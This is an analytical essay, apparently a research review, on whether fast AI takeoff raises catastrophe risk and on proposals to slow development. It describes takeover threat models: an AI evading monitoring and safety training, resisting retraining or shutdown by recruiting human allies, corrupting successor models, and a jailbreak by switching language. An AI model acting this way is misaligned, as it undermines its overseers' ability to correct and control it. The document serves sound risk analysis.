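| **Fast capability growth** | A few developers have far better AI than anyone else, and outsiders see little of it | Everyone sees what is happening and defenders get strong tools, but society depends on systems nobody has had time to understand |

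Sarma and colleagues discuss only two of these, fast growth with slow diffusion and slow growth with fast diffusion. They report that people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think capability and diffusion will advance together, while people who expect a rapid one think they could advance at different speeds.

Fast software progress with slow deployment worries some analysts because outsiders would see little of the progress, and the economy and employment figures would still look ordinary. Slow deployment would also widen the capability gap on which a decisive advantage depends. If AI advanced at ten times its normal pace and most organisations used AI that was two years old, they would be 20 years of normal progress behind the developer's best system. Banks, armies and regulators would then face that system with outdated tools.

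On the other hand, slow diffusion would make a dangerous system easier to switch off. If AI doesn't yet run power grids, payments or hospital wards, shutting down a model costs its developer money and inconveniences its users. Once these services depend on AI, people might hesitate for weeks over a shutdown because it would itself cause deaths. With slow diffusion, a misaligned system would also start with control over fewer things.

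If software progress is fast, whether slow or fast diffusion is more dangerous therefore depends on how an AI system would gain power. Slow diffusion looks worse if a takeover begins inside the developer, because the system's access to the company's computers doesn't depend on customers, and everyone else is poorly defended. Fast diffusion is worse if the system gains power mainly because society hands it more and more responsibility.

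### Six conditions for a quick catastrophe

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Pfizer researcher Luuk (2026) breaks the path from intelligence to catastrophe into six conditions. Luuk calls a step fast if it takes anywhere from minutes to a couple of weeks, and slow if it takes months to years.

| Condition | Luuk's judgement |
|---|---|
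| A superintelligent agent exists | Taken as given |
| It already has the knowledge it needs, or it doesn't | Depends partly on what people keep out of its reach |
| If it lacks the knowledge, it gets it quickly | Fails for many problems that need physical experiments, but plausible in purely digital fields |
| It quickly turns knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe | Depends on safeguards, such as approvals from several people |
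| With enough knowledge and control, it is able to cause a catastrophe | Follows from the way Luuk defines the terms |
| It quickly misuses that ability | Taken as given, because this is the alignment problem |

A quick catastrophe thus requires fast control and fast misuse, and also fast learning if the agent doesn't know enough at the start. Luuk mainly challenges the assumption of fast learning. An agent can think of a new drug in a second, but chemists need days or weeks to make it, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

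Luuk illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent searches for useful hypotheses among many useless ones. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise, it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, the chance that its next pick is useful is:

β + (1 − β) × *r*

If one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, its advantage rises toward a limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine times. Greater intelligence doesn't shorten the tests themselves. An agent that always made the best choice needed about 9 units of time when each test took one unit, and about 900 when each took 100.

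Waiting for approval slowed the smarter agent disproportionately, because it wasted so little time to begin with. When Luuk added long waits for permission at important steps in the digital case, the advantage of a β of 0.9 over a β of 0.1 fell from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8.

These results follow largely from how Luuk built the model. The ceiling of nine is the ratio of two numbers that Luuk chose. In the model, a smarter agent can choose better tests, but it can't design a quicker test, run several at once or work out the answer by reasoning. Luuk says that the simulation illustrates the argument and isn't an empirical model of real AI systems. The simulation is still useful for showing that a huge advantage in intelligence can produce only a modest advantage in time.

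The argument is strong against a takeover within days that depends on inventing something physical, but weaker against a takeoff lasting a few months. Three months of experiments would count as slow in Luuk's terms, but correction took four months in the earlier illustration. Physical research would also be faster for an attacker than drug development suggests, because an attacker doesn't have to prove that anything is safe.

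Luuk also describes two routes that avoid physical research. In one, something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists and the agent only has to get past its safeguards. In the other, the agent does everything through computers, where it can run thousands of trials quickly. Luuk accepts that safeguards may fail in purely digital settings, such as automated financial transfers, if the agent gets round them before anyone reacts. Luuk proposes putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or the approval of several people. Companies have a commercial reason to remove such steps, because the delay that makes them safe also makes the product less convenient.

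### What slow deployment does to the combined risk

Slow deployment has no direct effect on misalignment, because a system's goals come from its training. It could make misalignment slightly more likely, since developers would learn less from customers before training the next model. Slow deployment can therefore reduce the combined risk only by making decisive advantage or failed correction less likely.

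In the worked example, a fast takeoff raised the probability of a decisive advantage from 0.1 to 0.5 and the probability of failed correction from 0.3 to 0.8. If slow deployment cancelled both increases, the combined probability would fall from 0.078 to about 0.012. Multiplying the separate estimates would then be correct, because speed would affect only the probability of misalignment.

It is hard to argue that slow deployment would cancel these increases completely, because hacking, manipulation and the corruption of successors need so little deployment. Suppose instead that it removes half of each increase, so that the probabilities in a fast takeoff are 0.3 and 0.55. The combined probability is then 0.036, less than half the original figure. Multiplying the separate averages would give 0.023, still about a third too low. How far the risk falls depends mostly on how much an AI system could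 achieve through computers alone.

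## Does the case for catastrophe need a fast takeoff?

In the worked example, a fast takeoff had a 24% chance of ending in catastrophe and a slow one less than 1%. But if a slow takeoff is almost as dangerous as a fast one, speed explains little of the connection between misalignment, decisive advantage and failed correction. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the view that the two are similarly dangerous. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and Yudkowsky says the argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff.

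Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. But *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's statement of its case, doesn't list speed among its five points: AI won't stop at human level, superintelligence will pursue goals, those goals will probably be wrong, wrong goals would be lethal, and a strong enough policy response could still prevent this.

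### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers won't be able to learn from failure with superintelligence the way they usually do. When a bridge falls down, engineers find out why and design the next one differently. But if the first system able to take over the world is misaligned, they argue, nobody will get to build a corrected version.

*More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), a review of the book, objects that this argument rests on a hidden assumption that earlier systems are so different from superintelligence that studying them teaches people nothing. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people can practise on systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, so Collier concludes that they will have more than one try. She therefore thinks the book needs a radical discontinuity but hardly defends one. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass from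 the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, but that it has spent plenty of time in between.

Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that even if progress is gradual, there will be a first AI able to take over. He compares the situation to an asteroid spotted too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Engineers can draw on everything they know about spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. People may learn something useful from a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt, but they won't have gained experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

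Harms also thinks the first system able to take over might be the first to plot seriously, because a system with no chance of taking over gains nothing by plotting. He calls this a hard question and doesn't rest his argument on it.

Harms is right that there could be only one try even if progress is gradual, but that doesn't make failure likely. The outcome depends largely on how likely that first system is to have a fatal fault that no weaker system would reveal, like the permanently hidden problems Wentworth worries about.

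A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. It would then include all the intermediate systems Collier wants people to learn from, but each might exist for only a few weeks, which could be almost as bad for learning as a discontinuity.

### What Collier conceded

In the comments under Harms's post, Clara Collier agreed that she had put it too strongly when she wrote that the book's case rested on an intelligence explosion. The current version of her review has "fast takeoff" where Harms had quoted "intelligence explosion", and it no longer includes the claim that everything in the book depends on the idea. She still believed that the book's story needs a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors.

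Her remaining, narrower claim is that the book fails to answer a strong argument that people might be fine because progress will be gradual. She doesn't think gradual progress guarantees safety. She would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she rejects the claim that it certainly would.

Much of the exchange concerned the book's fictional takeover. A company leaves its new model, Sable, to think overnight for sixteen hours. Sable starts reasoning in concepts that the company's monitoring tools can't follow, and it finds a way around its safety training. Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable little ability to improve itself until after humanity has lost, to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Collier still saw a discontinuity, because Sable does in one night what no earlier model could.

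A commenter replied that earlier models in the story had also thought about how to avoid retraining, and that Sable was just the first clever enough to succeed. The overnight run was modelled on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, so the field had already seen a jump of that size. Collier answered that if Sable only does more of what its predecessors did, the lessons people learned from them should help contain it.

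However, those lessons can fail after a fairly small change. In late 2022, companies trained their chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes. In 2024, users could still get round the training by asking in Portuguese. The failure required only a situation the training hadn't covered, not a sudden jump in ability. But people survived the mistake and could correct it, which is the advantage Collier expects from gradual progress.

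Harms and Collier ended closer together than they began. Collier wrote that the book's case is "maybe plausible" without a discontinuity, but that she couldn't see an argument that it was certain. Harms liked that line and agreed that the book doesn't prove certainty. They still disagreed about how easily a misaligned superintelligence could take over, because Collier thinks this depends on the defenders as well as the AI.

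### Could people avoid the critical try?

Another commenter rejected the idea that people must get any single system right. On this view, many AI systems will gradually take on more responsibility, and people will fix faults in each generation as they appear. The commenter compared this to genetic engineering. If the technology kept improving, engineered people would eventually be better than everyone else at everything, but nobody would create "the superhuman" on a particular day. The engineered people would slowly gain more wealth and important jobs.

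A reply in the same thread stated the disagreement more precisely as whether there is ever a "sufficiently critical try", meaning an AI system that would take control of the world if its alignment failed. An optimist might expect that institutions and other AIs will always be able to contain a failure, so that no try is ever critical. Another might accept that a critical try will come, but expect people to be much better prepared by then, partly because earlier AIs will have helped them.

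The first kind of optimism depends on the defences growing along with the AI and on the defending AIs being trustworthy. If all the systems share a fault, one failure could quickly become many. Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have told a story about thousands of AIs around the world, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed.

### MacAskill and his critics

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, defended the second kind of optimism in his review of the book. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In his view, people can first align a system slightly below human level, then use each aligned system to help align the next, more capable one, so they won't have to align a superintelligence unaided.

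MacAskill's plan depends more on progress being continuous than on it being slow. His best guess is that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10–20% chance to much larger software explosions. If each step in his chain covers a year of normal progress, then at four times the normal pace people would have three months for each step.

One critic answered with the analogy of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. There will still be a first day on which a coup would succeed, and the general's good behaviour before then may not show what he will do afterwards. If a coup takes a thousand soldiers, the ruler has a thousand days to study the general, rather than the hundred he would have if he added ten soldiers a day. The extra days help only if studying the general reveals his intentions.

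The critic also doubted that AI helpers would solve the problem in time. A system too weak to notice that its goals differ from people's is probably too weak to do the hard alignment research, and a system strong enough to do the research might notice. On this view, a gradual takeoff is safer than a fast one but would still probably end in catastrophe.

MacAskill replied that he couldn't see how anyone could be so confident. He argued that to think failure is nearly certain, you must expect all the work done before superintelligence to be insufficient, including the work of near-human AIs and whatever people achieve in the time gained by keeping those AIs under control. The critic had also argued that MacAskill's approach relies on several doubtful assumptions, and that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them hold. MacAskill responded that a 10% chance of ruin is far lower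 than the book claims. He estimates the risk at between 1% and 10%, depending on how you define it.

A risk of around 10% is therefore close to common ground, and it would be extraordinarily high for any other technology. The general's story shows how a gradual approach could fail, but not whether the chance of failure is 10% or 90%. That depends on how much people can learn about an AI's goals before it becomes dangerous, and experiments on alignment training have so far produced mixed evidence on this.

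### How a gradual takeoff could still go wrong

Some problems could stay hidden for years even in a slow takeoff, because models would probably keep getting better at recognising tests. Developers might even make the problems harder to see by training a model until it stops expressing a wish for power. That training may remove only the expression, and the good results would then encourage everyone to trust the model with more.

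Known problems could also remain because nobody makes fixing them a priority. Collier thinks that most AI misbehaviour up to 2025 was technically fixable, but that companies often had other incentives. She considers it quite possible that people will fail through "power-seeking or maybe just laziness". Extra years don't help much if companies use them for more profitable work.

A longer takeoff also gives society more time to become dependent on AI. In 2025, one commenter argued that a ban on further development would cause a market crash, estimating that AI accounted for more than 10% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and perhaps 20% of American economic growth. Another pointed out that this objection would hardly have existed five years earlier, and asked whether it would be weaker or stronger in five more. Stopping might therefore cost far more once the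 danger is obvious than while it is still in doubt.

AI systems could exploit that reluctance. In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano warned that a system resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was dangerous or the government was abusing its power.

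People could also lose their influence without any AI rebelling, through a series of transfers of responsibility that might each be sensible at the time. One commenter described a 2015 workshop where somebody proposed that computers should never make life-or-death decisions. A participant who wrote software for allocating donor organs objected, because people in that field were proud that a fair system made those decisions instead of corruptible or biased humans.

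If institutions handed over a tenth of their remaining important decisions to AI systems each year, people would still make 35% of them after ten years but only 12% after twenty. No single year would look like a takeover. Competition could make the handover hard to reverse, since a company or army that returned decisions to people might lose to one that didn't. The handover would be a catastrophe only if the AI systems ended up using their influence against people's interests, or if losing control is itself a catastrophe. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how well AIs would treat people once they far outnumbered and outthought them. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and Kokotajlo put it above 50%, but both thought the world needed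 a plan in either case.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano made the best-known case for gradual takeoff in 2018. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

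This is not clear evidence that gradual takeoffs are deadly too, even though Christiano expected one. His main worry for the near future is that automated research will rapidly speed up AI development, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In that interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. If nearly all of the full-speed risk comes through superintelligence, his estimates imply that a takeover is more than 30% likely if superintelligence arrives within the year.

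A takeover by late 2029 would also be hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff on Christiano's own economic test. World output would first have to double within four years, and it is growing far too slowly to do that in time. In his earlier disagreement with Kokotajlo, Christiano expected AI to raise growth before people lost control. He now takes very seriously the possibility that people will lose control first. His warning is therefore better evidence that an expert on gradual takeoff has become worried about a fast one than that speed doesn't matter.

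### What depends on speed

Catastrophe doesn't require a fast takeoff. Hidden faults, dependence on AI and a slow loss of influence could each lead to catastrophe over decades, and neither Collier nor MacAskill denies that the risk is serious. But near-certainty of catastrophe is much harder to justify without a fast takeoff or a discontinuity, because a gradual takeoff gives people many opportunities to learn and change course. People might waste all of those opportunities, but anyone who is sure they will needs a reason to think the remaining problem is too hard for any amount of practice.

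Yudkowsky and Soares think they have such a reason, although according to Harms, even they think a wiser and better-prepared civilisation could build superintelligence safely. For them, the outcome depends mainly on how much people understand before they build it. A takeoff that lasts ten years instead of one would help only if people used the time to gain that understanding.

Someone as pessimistic as this can almost ignore takeoff speed when combining the three steps. If each step has a 95% chance in a fast takeoff and a 90% chance in a slow one, and a fast takeoff again has a 30% chance, the combined risk is 76.8%. Multiplying the three steps' average chances instead gives 76.6%.

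Suppose, using the more moderate numbers of the worked example, that a slow takeoff has an additional 10% chance of ending in a gradual loss of human influence, which does not require any single system to gain a decisive advantage. The total risk would rise from 7.8% to 14.8%, and the share that comes from fast takeoffs would fall from 92% to about half. Takeoff speed would still link the original three steps just as strongly, but about half of the total risk would no longer depend on that link.

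## Would slowing the takeoff lower the risk, and by how much?

If a fast takeoff makes catastrophe more likely, slowing it down should help. In the worked example, cutting the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 15% would lower the combined risk from 7.8% to 4.4%. But if a slow takeoff carries a separate 10% chance that people gradually lose their influence, the total risk would fall only from 14.8% to 12.9%.

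Both results assume that a deliberately slowed takeoff is as safe as one that would have been slow anyway. A slower takeoff gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also exposes them for longer to systems that aren't safe yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, weighs these two effects in a mathematical model. Two companion papers extend the model to competing companies and rival countries.

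### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan's takeoff begins when AI can do all of a company's programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 along the way. The danger has two sources:

- **State hazard** is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability. It adds up for as long as the model is in use.
- **Step hazard** is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how quickly.

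Gan compares these to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain and the danger of each stretch climbed. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both:

hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard and d*F*/d*t* is the pace of progress. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. In Gan's main scenario, ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to *S* each month, so the danger from a model of any given capability halves about every eight months.

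Adding up the hazard over a takeoff of *T* months gives the cumulative hazard, *H*:

*H* = ∫ (hazard per month) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T*

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%.

If people learn nothing from safety research, slowing the takeoff raises the risk. The steps add the same danger at any speed, but the state hazard accumulates over more months. If the two sources contribute equally to a 75% risk over 18 months, stretching the takeoff to 36 months doubles the state hazard's contribution, which raises the cumulative hazard to 2.08 and the risk to about 88%.

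### Two very different answers

Safety learning can reverse this result, but by how much depends on when the danger arises. As a simplified illustration, suppose that capability rises at a constant speed, *h* and *k* never change, and *S* grows by *σ* each month. Then:

*H* = (*hT* + *k*) × (1 − e^(−*σT*)) / (*σT*)

The first bracket is the danger before any safety research, and the rest of the formula is the average fraction of that danger that remains afterwards. Suppose *σ* is 0.086 and the two sources of danger are again equal for an 18-month takeoff, which has a 75% risk. Stretching the takeoff to 36 months multiplies the first bracket by 1.5 but lowers the average fraction remaining from 0.51 to 0.31. These changes nearly cancel out, so the risk falls only to about 72%.

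*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a much larger benefit. Three companies racing for the same market finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared rule that limits each company's capability research stretches the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the risk to about 6%. If each company also had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, the risk would be about 4%.

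| Length of takeoff | Risk with no safety learning | Risk in the simplified illustration | Risk in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 30 months | 84% | 73% | 47% |
| 55 months | 94% | 69% | 12% |
| 69 months | 96% | 67% | 6% |

The last two columns use the same rate of learning. In the illustration, the danger is greatest on the first day, before anyone has learned anything, so the risk stays above 58% however long the takeoff lasts. In Gan's scenario, the first systems are almost harmless. At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 at the end. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months.

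In both cases, a 12-month pause at the start allows a year of safety research that cuts all later danger to 36% of what it would have been. But the pause also means living with the first model for another year, which adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard in Gan's scenario, compared with 0.57 in the illustration. As a result, the risk falls to 40% in Gan's scenario but only to 65% in the illustration.

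The rule behind Gan's 69-month takeoff does little to slow the dangerous part. It limits capability research to 0.06% of each company's computing power, which doubles every six months. Gan's equations imply that AI takes about 64 months to get through the weaker half of the capability range and less than five for the stronger half. The risk falls mainly because people have done 51 more months of safety research by the end, which makes a model of any given strength about 80 times less dangerous.

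The benefit therefore depends on whether lessons from weak models still apply to much stronger ones. The evidence from alignment training experiments is mixed, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The rule would also do little to lengthen the correction window if the first recognisable sign of danger appeared only in the stronger half.

Gan takes the 75% from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers its numbers only "for the sake of example". In that example, a limit on each company's risk brings the total down to around 40%. Gan represents this limit as a 12-month pause and chooses the rate of safety learning that reproduces the 40%. Gan therefore assumes rather than shows that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and uses the model to work out what else would follow. With a starting risk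 of 25% and similar assumptions, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

### What companies do with the extra time

How much a year's delay lowers the risk can depend heavily on how companies use it. In Gan's scenario, a steady limit on capability research that delays the end by 12 months lowers the risk from 75% to 47%. A year's pause at the start lowers it to 40% if companies continue their ordinary safety research. If they also move the computing power from capability research to safety research, the risk falls to 15%.

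If safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons never go out of date, Gan finds that the best time to pause is at the very beginning. A pause that starts after about month 16 makes catastrophe more likely, because the existing model is dangerous by then and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

This result assumes that companies keep using the existing model during the pause and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If they switched the model off, waiting would be much safer. If the danger continued after the takeoff, the knowledge gained during a late pause would protect people for longer.

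AI Futures Project would rather slow the later stages, when the risk of going too fast is greater and more capable AI could help with alignment. Gan's model gives this view some support. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early lessons stop applying, the best time for a one-year pause moves to about month 9. The remaining risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

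Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception and other dangerous behaviour. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

### Proposals to slow down

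In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so the letter would affect the risk only if governments later used those tools.

AI Futures Project responded with four options for regulating American companies. The last column lists the steps each rule seems most likely to affect.

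| Rule | Example | Step it would make less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Failed correction |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Misalignment and failed correction |
| Delay before using models for AI research | Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Misalignment in later models, and failed correction |
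| Limit on risk | Each company may create less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Potentially all three |

If a company had to wait nine months before using a model to build others, the public would probably use the model first, and outsiders could find a fault before it spread to later models. The rule would have its largest effect in a fast takeoff, when a nine-month-old model would be far behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow development only slightly.

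A limit of 1% a month would still allow an enormous risk. By comparison, the US aviation regulator limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. The AI Futures Project thinks that even the 1% limit might be extremely hard to meet while AI is improving so quickly.

Any rule that slows every company also makes a decisive advantage less likely, because a lead of a few months gives a smaller advantage in capability when progress is slower.

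AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin when AI can fully automate programming, but its members disagree about whether it should begin now. Their median forecasts for when AI will be able to fully automate programming range from 2027 to 2030.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies, and limit how quickly AI can improve itself. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

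Such a wait sets a minimum length for each round of the feedback loop, although older models can keep doing research in the meantime. Even if training takes no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six rounds a year, and a 14-day wait allows at most 26.

The wait would mainly reduce the chance that a misaligned model corrupts its successors, because staff could examine it first. Fourteen days may be too short, since OpenAI took 73 days to detect and diagnose what its agents were doing in the Hugging Face incident.

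Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. This is a substantial delay when American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Amodei wrote (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). During the delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

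Anthropic will wait longer if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January. Amodei also says the company would stop building AI if it came to believe nobody could build it safely. Anthropic itself would judge whether either condition held.

Restraint by a single company lowers the risk much less than a rule for all companies. Gan calculates that if one of three companies almost stopped its capability research, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement under a common rule.

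The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, applies more widely but sets no limit on speed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

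Audits could still reduce misalignment and failed correction by pushing companies to do more safety work. But in Gan's model, companies that feel safer also speed up. If the three companies each raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

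### Rivals that don't slow down

A slowdown in one country gives less cautious developers elsewhere time to catch up. AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. American rules alone could therefore create a delay of about a year. A delay like the one in Gan's 69-month takeoff would almost certainly require an international agreement.

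If the United States stopped advancing its AI, China would need longer than its current lag to catch up, because it learns so much from American models and research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. That country takes 12 months to catch up once the leader stops, but would take only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader.

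Some national rules could make the world less safe. In Gan's calculations, a monthly limit on risk and a delay on using new models for AI research both lower the leader's own risk but raise the global risk. They slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, which lets the rival catch up when AI is already very capable. This makes a decisive advantage less likely for the leader but possibly more likely for the rival.

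AI Futures Project argues that racing ahead doesn't guarantee the United States a lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China might obtain a powerful model soon after they build it. Slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters most.

If both countries agreed to pause, the agreement could weaken over time. Their computing power would keep growing, so a country that secretly resumed development could reach the other's level sooner. In Gan's example, the weaker country could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in less than six months after two years.

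Gan estimates that the agreement would remain worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last nearly 32 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement wouldn't be worthwhile even at the start. These estimates depend on assumed costs and benefits, but computing power would keep growing during any long pause. If the agreement collapsed, that power could drive a faster takeoff than the one the countries had tried to prevent.

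### Who checks, and who decides?

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing. A company might label capability research as safety research, and much real research contributes to both. AI Futures Project therefore suggests making companies publish the results and most of the code from their required safety research. A company that used this research to improve capabilities would then also help its competitors.

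A limit on risk is harder to enforce, because somebody has to estimate the risk. Companies would press the assessors to call their models safe. AI Futures Project thinks auditors with the same access as employees could enforce most rules within the United States. Under an international agreement, inspectors would also have to look for data centres that a government had kept secret.

According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Amodei's proposals received a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself instead of the public.

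In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it isn't an argument against slowing the race.

The danger of capture also varies between proposals. A leading company might welcome expensive audits that smaller rivals couldn't afford, or a pause that preserved its lead. AI Futures Project points out that limits on computing power would apply equally to all frontier companies, but a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. This makes the limit on risk one of the easiest proposals to abuse, although the group considers it the best option if governments carry it out well.
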